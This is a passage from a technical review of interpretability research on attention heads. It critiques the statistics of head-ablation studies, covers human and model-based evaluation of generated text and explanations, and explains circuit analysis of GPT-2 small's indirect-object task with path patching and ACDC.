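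Naufil sorted the heads by whether removing them changed the score in English, Hindi, both or neither, without setting a threshold for what counted as a change. He lists 31 heads as affecting only English and 12 as affecting neither language, which leaves 341 heads, or 89%, whose removal changed the Hindi score. The model is unlikely to need that many heads for Hindi. In one of his examples, removing any one of eight heads changed the same answer from "insoluble" to "soluble" uranium compounds. The model probably gave the two answers similar probabilities, so almost any disturbance could change its answer.

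How many questions would be enough? The intact and altered models answer the same ones, so only the answers that change carry information. Suppose removing a head turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Then a fraction $c = 0.06$ of answers change and accuracy falls by $d = 0.02$. If one counts each question as −1, 0 or +1, the variance is $c - d^2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is

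$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(c - d^2)}{d^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0596}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}170 .$$

If the intact model gets 80% right, detecting the 2-point drop with different questions for each model would take about 6,500 questions per model. With 500 shared questions, the chance of detecting it is only about 45%. If removing each of 384 heads changed 6% of the answers at random, the most extreme heads would appear to change accuracy by about 3 points. A search like Naufil's would rank such heads above one with a real effect of 2 points.

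The earlier study of language heads by Liu, Song and colleagues is more convincing because it included random groups for comparison and tested each group across many languages.

### Per-layer supervision in a Dual-Stream model

Two companion papers to the Dual-Stream study test what happens when one removes heads from related models. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, wants to make ablations more informative by reducing self-repair. An ordinary model has to predict the next token only after its last layer. Kerce's model, which has six layers and a frozen token stream, also has to predict it after each earlier layer. With $L_\ell$ for the loss after layer $\ell$, training minimises

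$$L_6 + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=1}^{5} \frac{\ell}{6}\, L_\ell .$$

The idea is that layers will duplicate one another less if each must make progress by itself. Kerce compared this model with one trained without the extra losses. In each model, he zeroed either a pair of what he calls entity heads or a pair of what he calls anchor heads, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Winograd cases are sentences like the one about the chicken and the road, where the reader needs knowledge of the world to tell what "it" refers to.

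| Task | Cases | Heads zeroed | With per-layer supervision | Without | Reported ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce summarises this as effects "5 to 23 times larger". The 23 comes from dividing 1.15% by 0.05%. The 95% intervals are −0.38% to 3.12% for the first number and −0.12% to 0.23% for the second, so neither is distinguishable from zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any ratio. Removing the heads also made the right answer slightly more likely, which is the opposite of what should happen if the heads help. Because the effects vary so much from case to case, confirming an average of 1.15% would take about 240 cases.

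The spread of the effects is better evidence. Across the 50 Winograd cases, the standard deviation was 6.32% with per-layer supervision and 0.63% without, so removing these heads evidently disturbs the supervised model's answers more.

Kerce reports the capitalisation effect as −11.4% in his table but −2.7% in his figure. For the comparison model, the table gives −2.1% and the figure −0.7%. The table and figure may use different measures, because another of his figures plots capitalisation as a ratio, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy. The test has only eight cases, so one unusual sentence could account for much of the effect in either the table or the figure.

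The gender comparison uses the wrong heads. Kerce zeroed heads with the same numbers in both models, but as with the pronoun test, heads with the same number need not do the same job. In his figure, zeroing the other pair, the entity heads, lowered the probability of the right gender by 3.3% in the comparison model. Zeroing the more important pair in the supervised model lowered it by only 2.0%. The supervised model's supposed advantage of 6.7 to 1 therefore becomes a disadvantage when the more important pair in each model is compared.

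Kerce also claims that in the supervised model the entity heads handle capitalisation and the anchor heads handle gender, which would be a double dissociation. But his grid of results omits the anchor heads' effect on capitalisation, one of the four numbers needed to support the claim.

He removed heads only from the last layer. Self-repair comes largely from later layers, so here only the last feed-forward network and the final normalisation could compensate. The experiment therefore hardly tests whether per-layer supervision reduces redundancy, as intended. It would be a better test to remove heads from the second or third layer, and to train several models of each kind, since a single pair can differ by chance.

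### Suppressing recency heads

In the other companion paper, Kerce and Fox ask whether one can remove a model's sensitivity to word order without harming its grasp of meaning. They use sentences like the earlier one about the key and the box, in both orders. Heads whose attention to the intended noun depends strongly on its position count as recency heads. After zeroing these heads, they measured semantic preference, which is the average attention from the pronoun to the tool minus the attention to the container. They report the damage as Cohen's $d$, the change divided by the standard deviation:

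| Model | Heads zeroed | Preference before | Preference after | Share lost | Cohen's $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained attention | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| Standard transformer | 3 | Not given | Not given | | −0.298 |
| Constrained attention and feed-forward | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

The model in the first row, Kerce and Fox's preferred design, lost 86% of its preference for the tool. They call this damage minimal, although the loss is proportionally larger than in the model they describe as suffering catastrophic damage. The effect size is small because the preference started at only about half a percentage point of attention and varied a lot between sentences. This is another floor effect, since the model had almost no semantic preference to lose.

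The headline comparison, 0.158 against 0.672, is between the preferred design and a variant that Kerce and Fox themselves consider too constrained to learn well. The standard transformer's figure is 0.298, which differs from the preferred design's by a factor of 1.9 instead of 4.2. The 58 test items also come from only 12 pairs of sentences, so they are far from 58 independent observations.

Semantic preference is a measure of attention, so the experiment doesn't show whether either model became worse at predicting anything. The heads' positions also matter, because zeroing a head can change attention only in later layers. Kerce and Fox locate the preferred design's recency heads mostly in the last two of its six layers, where they have little or no later attention to disturb. The over-constrained variant's recency heads are in an early layer, and the standard transformer's are in one early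 and one late layer. The preferred design might look robust simply because of where its recency heads are. Kerce and Fox list the suppression of random heads as a control but give no results for it. Suppressing random heads from the same layers would show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

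## Human judgement of generated text and of explanations

People can judge the text that a model writes, or they can judge an explanation of what one of its heads does. Ratings of text measure how much a design choice or an edit to the model worsens the text for readers. If readers like a model's stories less after head H is removed, H was useful, but the ratings would be the same whether it resolved pronouns or closed quotation marks. Ratings of an explanation measure whether people can understand and use it. People can understand the explanation "H finds the person the pronoun refers to" even if it is false.

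### Likelihood and perceived quality

Researchers who report only loss often assume that a model that predicts human text well will also write well. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) explains this assumption by reasoning that text more probable under a model of human writing should be more human-like, so people should rate it higher.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found an exception. They had GPT-2 continue web text using beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest total probability, and the model repeated phrases in loops. Its perplexity on this text was about 1.5, compared with about 12 on human text. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers an explanation. Text that people rate highly tends to be about as predictable to the model as a typical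 sample from it, while the most probable text is far more predictable. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), raters gave beam search 2.00 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for contrastive search, another way of choosing words, and 3.26 for human text.

These perplexities describe generated text, whereas the Dual-Stream losses come from predicting human text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why the two behave differently. If a generator $G$ writes texts of $L$ tokens and another model $R$ scores them, then

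$$\log \text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{L}\big[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\big],$$

where $H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator's output and the second term measures how far that output departs from what $R$ expects. With human text in place of $G$, the entropy is the same for every model under comparison. With generated text, a generator can lower the score by writing the same thing every time.

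To demonstrate this, Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real web text. The usual check for repetition, which measures the variety of tokens within each sample, didn't reveal the problem either, because the program's output scored higher than real text.

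Perplexity on human text avoids this problem, but it can stay low for a model that mostly writes gibberish. Suppose one model writes well, and a second imitates it in 1% of texts and writes gibberish in the other 99%. The second model gives any human text at least a hundredth of the probability that the first gives it, so its loss summed over the whole text is higher by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. In a text of 100 tokens, that is 0.046 nats per token, which is less than the 0.06 by which Kronecker mixing raised the loss.

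Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) argued in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a model can have low perplexity and still often write badly, and that human raters can fail to notice when a model copies sentences from its training data. They proposed combining human ratings with model probabilities by testing how well a classifier given both could tell human from machine text.

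Likelihood sometimes tracks quality closely. In *ContextBench* (2025), five annotators rated the fluency of 80 altered story passages, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the passages' likelihood. But the passages ranged from incoherent to perfectly natural, and a language model's likelihoods easily separate these. Readers comparing two Dual-Stream models would probably have to notice subtler differences.

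### Ratings of steered text

Most human ratings of altered models come from studies of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Attention heads also add vectors to the residual stream, so these studies give some idea of how editing heads might change the text.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the model's average activation on texts with other emotional labels from its average on texts with that one. They then added the difference at every layer, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 0.35. Each of 190 people read 48 responses to one of 19 prompts and rated their emotions and comprehensibility from 0 to 7. Some of the averages:

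| Strength | Disgust, when steering to disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear, when steering to fear | Comprehensibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which hardly affects comprehensibility. But readers saw only a little disgust or fear at that strength, and most of the emotional effect came at strengths that made the text harder to follow. When strength increased from 0.25 to 0.35, perceived disgust rose by only 0.32 while comprehensibility fell by 1.89.

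The readers also noticed side effects. At full strength, steering towards anger raised perceived anger by 2.19 points and perceived disgust by 1.98. Subtracting the largest unintended change from the intended one, as is done for ablation selectivity, leaves only 0.21 points. Steering towards disgust scores 1.68, because it raised perceived disgust by 4.11 points and lowered perceived joy by 2.43.

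In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics such as fishing or islands. Their method removes from the steering vector whatever the topic shares with other topics. They compared it with three other steering methods and with the unsteered model, using 60 instructions and 23 raters who didn't know which method had produced which text. The raters scored fluency before they saw the instruction, and relevance to the instruction before they saw the topic, so they couldn't mark a response down on fluency for not mentioning fishing.

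The new method scored 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines all three ratings, and no other method scored above 0.66. However, the combined score does not show that raters found the steered text less fluent than the unsteered text on 33% of instructions and less relevant on 41%.

*DRESSing Up LLM* (2025) changes a model's writing style by editing the outputs of selected attention heads. As the number of edited heads grew, the language got worse and its meaning drifted. The paper attributes this to the extra heads bringing in more content unrelated to style. Editing a long list of "pronoun heads" could cause a similar problem if only the first few have much to do with pronouns.

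### How far raters agree

The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between texts, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. In the emotion study, Diallo and colleagues report single-rater reliabilities of 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the emotions and 0.05 for surprise. When the ratings of ten raters are averaged, reliability is 0.71 to 0.87 for the five and 0.28 for surprise. In their abstract, they give only the range from 0.71 to 0.87 and call reliability high.

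Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is roughly

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

Reaching 0.8 takes 13 raters per text when $r = 0.24$ and 76 when $r = 0.05$. All these values are for emotions. Diallo and colleagues give none for comprehensibility, which matters more for testing whether an intervention damages the text.

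In the topic study, two raters gave a text the same fluency score 71.1% of the time. But 77% of texts got the top score, and two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree on about 62–65% of texts. The usual correction for chance therefore gives an agreement of only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Xenos and colleagues instead report 0.78, using a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. The two numbers are compatible because the raters agreed that most of the texts were fine, but agreed less on which ones weren't. Most texts (202 of 296) had only one rater, so averaging across raters couldn't help much.

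In *ContextBench*, by contrast, the average of five raters had a reliability of 0.95. Its texts varied far more in fluency, which makes it easier for raters to agree.

### Does generation survive sharpened attention?

Kerce and Fox tested their models with attention scores multiplied by up to 16. They write that the models still "generate semantically appropriate continuations" and keep their syntax intact, but they give no ratings or samples of generated text. Their evidence is the losses discussed earlier and attention maps for a single passage.

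The losses can't show whether the generated text is functional, because they measure how well a model predicts the next token when all the previous ones come from a human author. A model generating text predicts from its own output, so one bad word becomes part of the context for the next. An extra 0.3 nats on human text might mean slightly clumsier prose, or a model that starts repeating itself after two sentences. Judging whether the text is functional also requires a baseline, because these models have about 29 million parameters and their text may not be very good even without sharpening.

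A blind comparison of two models would be fairly simple. Both models would continue the same openings from held-out teaching material, with the same length limit and sampling settings, and raters would see each pair of continuations in random order. They would say which is better written and, separately, which follows better from the opening. Some pairs should be two samples from the same model, where neither set should win by more than chance. Others should compare a model's continuation with the original author's, to show how far even the better models are from human text.

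Suppose one wants an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55 to 45 at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55-0.5)^2} \approx 780 .$$

An even split would also be informative. With this many judgements, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an even split would make a preference stronger than about 53.5 to 46.5 unlikely.

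Judgements are less informative when they share a rater or a pair of texts. With $m$ judgements in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, a study needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. For example, a study that needs 780 independent judgements would need nearly 2,900 if ten people judged every pair and their choices correlated at 0.3, a factor of 3.7. Having 780 different pairs judged once each would avoid this increase, but if each rater judged 20 pairs and the correlation within raters was 0.05, the total would still rise to about 1,520.

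The five most useful tests would compare each of the three mixing designs with and without sharpening, and the dense design with each of the other two when none is sharpened. Correcting for five tests raises the requirement to about 1,170 independent judgements per test, or roughly 5,800 in all. The raters in the topic study took about 30 minutes for 17 or 18 texts. At that pace, all five tests would take about 165 hours of rating, which is reasonable for a paper whose main claims depend on them.

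If readers couldn't tell the sharpened models' text from the rest, Kerce and Fox would be right that the ability to generate text survives sharpening. They would still need other evidence that the models run "discrete algorithms", because attention was already narrow before sharpening.

### Language models as judges

Having a language model do the rating would be cheaper still. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They also found that model judges tend to favour longer answers, and saw some signs that they favour their own.

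Those models are now old, but recent studies still find differences between model judges and people. Xenos and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, rate the same texts as their human raters. The model and the raters ranked the five methods in the same order. For individual texts, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.548 for topic, 0.548 for relevance and only 0.194 for fluency. People gave most texts the top fluency score, while the model gave 59% of them the middle one.

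Part of the disagreement between the model and the human raters may come from their instructions. Both were told to ignore whether a response felt complete, which mattered because many responses stopped mid-sentence at the length limit, but the model was also told to note awkward transitions and unnatural phrasing. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation mainly to how few texts people marked down. A stronger judge might do better, but the human scores hardly agree with each other, so no judge can agree closely with them.

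Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of emotional intensity, though their abstract describes these as ratings of quality. For each emotion, they correlated average human ratings with average classifier scores across the eight steering strengths. Averages that both rise with steering strength will correlate highly even if the raters and the classifier disagree about many individual texts. They also show that human and model scores for comprehensibility begin to fall at about the same strength, but they used the same model to write and score the texts.

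For the Dual-Stream comparison, a model judge could screen all the pairs, provided it was shown each pair in both orders and people rated a random subset. Sharpening would probably damage fluency first, and fluency is also where the judge and the people agreed least in the topic study.

### Whether people can use an explanation

A model that predicts text better is not necessarily easier to understand. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) showed this for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. The researchers took the most probable words of a topic, added one word that didn't belong, and asked people to find it. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder "apple" is easy to find. If people can't find the intruder, the topic probably doesn't mean much to them. Models with better held-out likelihood sometimes produced topics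 in which people found the intruder less often.

The Dual-Stream design's constraints raise the loss. Kerce and Fox describe the increase as a tradeoff for interpretability, but they haven't tested whether people understand the constrained models any better.

A simulatability test asks whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used such tests on five ways of explaining classifiers of text and tabular data. Participants saw some of a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new cases. The new cases came without explanations, because these could have given the model's decision away. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that participants couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

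Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, helped with tabular data. Another method, which compares a case with typical examples, helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* when language models explained their own answers. People often drew wrong conclusions from these explanations about how the model would answer related questions, and more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate conclusions.

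The Dual-Stream design would suit such a test. Kerce and Fox identify head 0 as a hub from the table of Kronecker weights. They also suggest that heads 0 and 4 could make up for a poor choice by head 3. One could give the table to half of a group of engineers and ask everyone to predict which head's removal would do the most damage in new examples. If the engineers with the table didn't predict better than the others, it would be hard to call the table an explanation of how the heads work together.

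A good score would still not prove the explanation true. As with probes, the test has to include cases where competing explanations predict different behaviour, such as sentences about Anna and Maria, where a head that tracks identity should act differently from one that copies gender.

### Scoring written descriptions

Researchers increasingly have language models write the explanations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work, most of which describes single neurons or learned features instead of heads. The most common way to score a description is an automated simulatability test. A second language model reads the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is based on how well these predictions correlate with the real activity. In the 2023 OpenAI study that introduced the method,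 only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may come from the second model's skill at spotting patterns rather than from a good description. Other automated methods check whether the component responds more to examples that fit the description than to ones that don't, or compare the description with a known label. The survey describes interventions as the most rigorous test. For example, if a feature supposedly promotes words about law, switching it on should make such words more likely. Yet the survey's overview lists 11 studies that use simulated activity and only three that use interventions.

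It lists seven with human evaluation, in which people mostly judged whether a description was plausible, readable or correct given the texts that activate the component most. In one, people checked whether the component's effect on the model's output matched its description. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that human evaluation is rare in this field because labelling a component that responds to several unrelated things is difficult and expensive, and because researchers have mostly written their explanations for other experts.

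In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), five graduate students checked GPT-4o's descriptions of 272 attention heads in two models. GPT-4o worked from lists showing which tokens each head's weights map to which others, such as countries to capitals. In 80% of cases, it was right about whether there was a pattern. Where the students saw a pattern, GPT-4o described one 95% of the time, and the students called fewer than 2% of the descriptions poor.

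These numbers imply that GPT-4o mostly erred by finding patterns that weren't there. Missed patterns can account for at most 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, so at least 15 must come from heads where the students saw no pattern. For anyone compiling a list of specialised heads, false patterns are more worrying than missed ones. The students judged only whether the descriptions fitted the lists, and a head whose weights map countries to capitals may rarely do so when the model is running.

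### Published findings as an answer key

Researchers can compare a new explanation with what experts have already published instead of asking people to rate it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for six published circuit analyses, including the one for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that could inspect attention, see which tokens a component favoured, and patch activations. It examined each component separately, running about 14 experiments on average, and wrote a description. GPT-5 then picked the published description that matched best.

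The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that gave the same model a fixed set of results and had it write its description in one go. The published analyses sort each circuit's components into two to seven groups, so picking at random would produce some matches, and would be right half the time when there are only two groups.

Some answers in the key were doubtful. The original researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still fairly describe what the head does in the Mary and John prompts, but in that case an agent loses marks for testing a wider range of sentences, as a good researcher would.

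Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, it listed individual heads by number with their published roles. This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own terms, and still made mistakes. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Performance barely changed at moderate levels of scrambling but dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the results were scrambled. The experiments therefore did matter, but at lower levels of scrambling Claude could have been either finding the real pattern despite the noise or filling the gaps from memory.

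As an alternative that needs no answer key, they propose swapping heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the query-key parts and the output-value parts separately, and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the probabilities for the next token. A grouping of heads then gets a score between −1 and 1, which is high if heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group.

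On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. But on an acronym-completion task, the experts' grouping scored 0.16, while the best run of each automated system reached 0.30. In four of the five tasks tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts'.

Haklay and colleagues offer the method as a proof of concept, and it has obvious weaknesses. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes little, so they will look alike whatever they do. Two heads that do the same job may also use different directions of the residual stream, so swapping their weights could break both. Even a perfect grouping doesn't show that the heads' labels are right, because a group of heads that copy gender would score just as well if someone had labelled them all pronoun resolvers.

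## Circuit analysis: finding which heads carry out which operations

Circuit analysis tries to work out what each component involved in a behaviour reads and writes, and which later components use its output. It treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so each node has an edge to every later one. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can produce the behaviour without the rest.

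### One sentence in GPT-2 small

The standard example is the Mary and John task, which several of the studies above reused. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

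A simple procedure would solve the task: list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | That the word before was "John" |
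| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the earlier "John" was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the earlier "John" was |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | The opposite of "Mary" |
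| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly "Mary", if the name movers are missing |

Ordinary activation patching can't establish who passes what to whom. If patching head 7.3 makes the model fail, the effect could have travelled through any of the later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests the link between one sender head and one receiver:

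1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to"), and save the activations. No name repeats in the second version, so it has no right answer.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from the altered sentence and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver now gets as input. The change can reach it only directly or through feed-forward layers.
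3. Run the original a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond. The fall in the logit gap measures how much the link matters.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final logits lowered the gap most. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object, which suggests that they copy it but doesn't prove it. To test the copying separately, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by each head's output-value matrices and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. A head that copied only "female" would be unlikely to pass this test, since its output wouldn't distinguish Mary from other women.

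Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 widened the gap instead. These heads also attend to names, but their 98% score on the copying test was measured with the sign of their output reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct them to "Mary". The researchers found the four S-inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. When they patched the paths from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

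The S-inhibition heads could be passing on a name to avoid or a place in the sentence to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where only the names differed, only the positions differed, or both did. "Inverted" means that the signal pointed to Mary instead of John:

| Name signal | Logit gap, original position signal | Logit gap, inverted position signal |
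| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model favour "John", while inverting the name signal alone only halves the gap. The heads therefore mostly pass on position, along with some information about the name. The claim about pronoun head H lacks a similar experiment to distinguish between the rival accounts, identity and gender.

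Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found the duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the position signal. Changing the positions in these heads' outputs did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping the positions did less than 8% as much. Induction heads normally raise the probability of the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads use their output as a pointer instead, so the label "induction head" would have suggested the wrong operation. A last round of path patching, into the induction heads' keys, found the previous token heads.

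Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Removing all three name movers lowered the gap by only 5%, because of the self-repair described earlier. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. "Backup name mover" is a looser label than "name mover", because four of the eight behave much like name movers, but one mainly attends to the first "John" and another writes against the name it attends to.

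The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers, whose contribution is unknown. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers made the model unable to do the task.

### Checks from outside the original experiments

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for the same links in the model's weights, without running any sentences. Each head writes into a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and reads its queries, keys and values from other such parts. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$ are the angles between two of these parts, their overlap is

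$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

which runs from 0 for no shared directions to 64 for identical parts. Two random parts would score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

Some of the highest scores are for the connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and from previous token head 4.11 to the keys of induction heads, which is good independent support for two steps of the circuit. But none of the 20 strongest value connections runs from a duplicate token or induction head to an S-inhibition head, so the weights offer less support for the middle step. Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced head 0.10 with 0.5 on their list of duplicate token heads, because 0.5 scored highest in their replication.

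A good explanation should also predict the model's mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it made this mistake only 0.4% of the time, so the added length doesn't explain the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account doesn't cover.

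### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit $C$. $F(C)$ is the average logit gap when only the heads in $C$ work normally and every other head outputs its average over the three-name sentences. $M$ is the full model, and $K$ is a set of heads removed from both $C$ and $M$.

| Criterion | Quantity | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
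| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ | Small | 0.46, or 13% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ | Small for every $K$ within $C$ | Up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56 |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ | Large for every head $v$, with some choice of $K$ | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

The circuit reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But a smaller version with 13 heads, and no backup or negative heads, matches the model more closely, differing by only 0.1. Someone who looked at faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit and miss the backup heads.

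The stripped-down circuit is incomplete because it lacks the backups. They keep the gap wide when the name movers are removed from the full model, but in the stripped-down circuit nothing replaces the name movers and the gap collapses. The 26-head circuit behaved like the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit's gap differ from the model's by up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. The 26-head circuit did no better than the stripped-down one on this search.

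Minimality is easier to satisfy than completeness, because completeness has to hold for every $K$, whereas for minimality the researcher may pick the $K$ that makes a head look most important. Even so, some heads contributed only about 1% of the gap, or 0.04 logits.

### Automating the search

Path patching by hand takes a lot of time and judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ and works back from the output. For each edge $e$ in the remaining graph $H$, it substitutes the activation from an altered prompt, and it deletes the edge for good if

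$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, and the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$.

On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any number above 17 is a sensible continuation, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less successful at finding the negative name movers, which are heads that hurt performance. With the logit gap as its measure, ACDC missed them because deleting them looked harmless. With $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, it found them only at very small thresholds.

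ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the method soon becomes impractical. (Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, say that the cost grows exponentially, but that doesn't follow from the algorithm.)

Syed and colleagues avoid the separate runs by estimating the effect of every edge at once. Their method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the slope of the loss:

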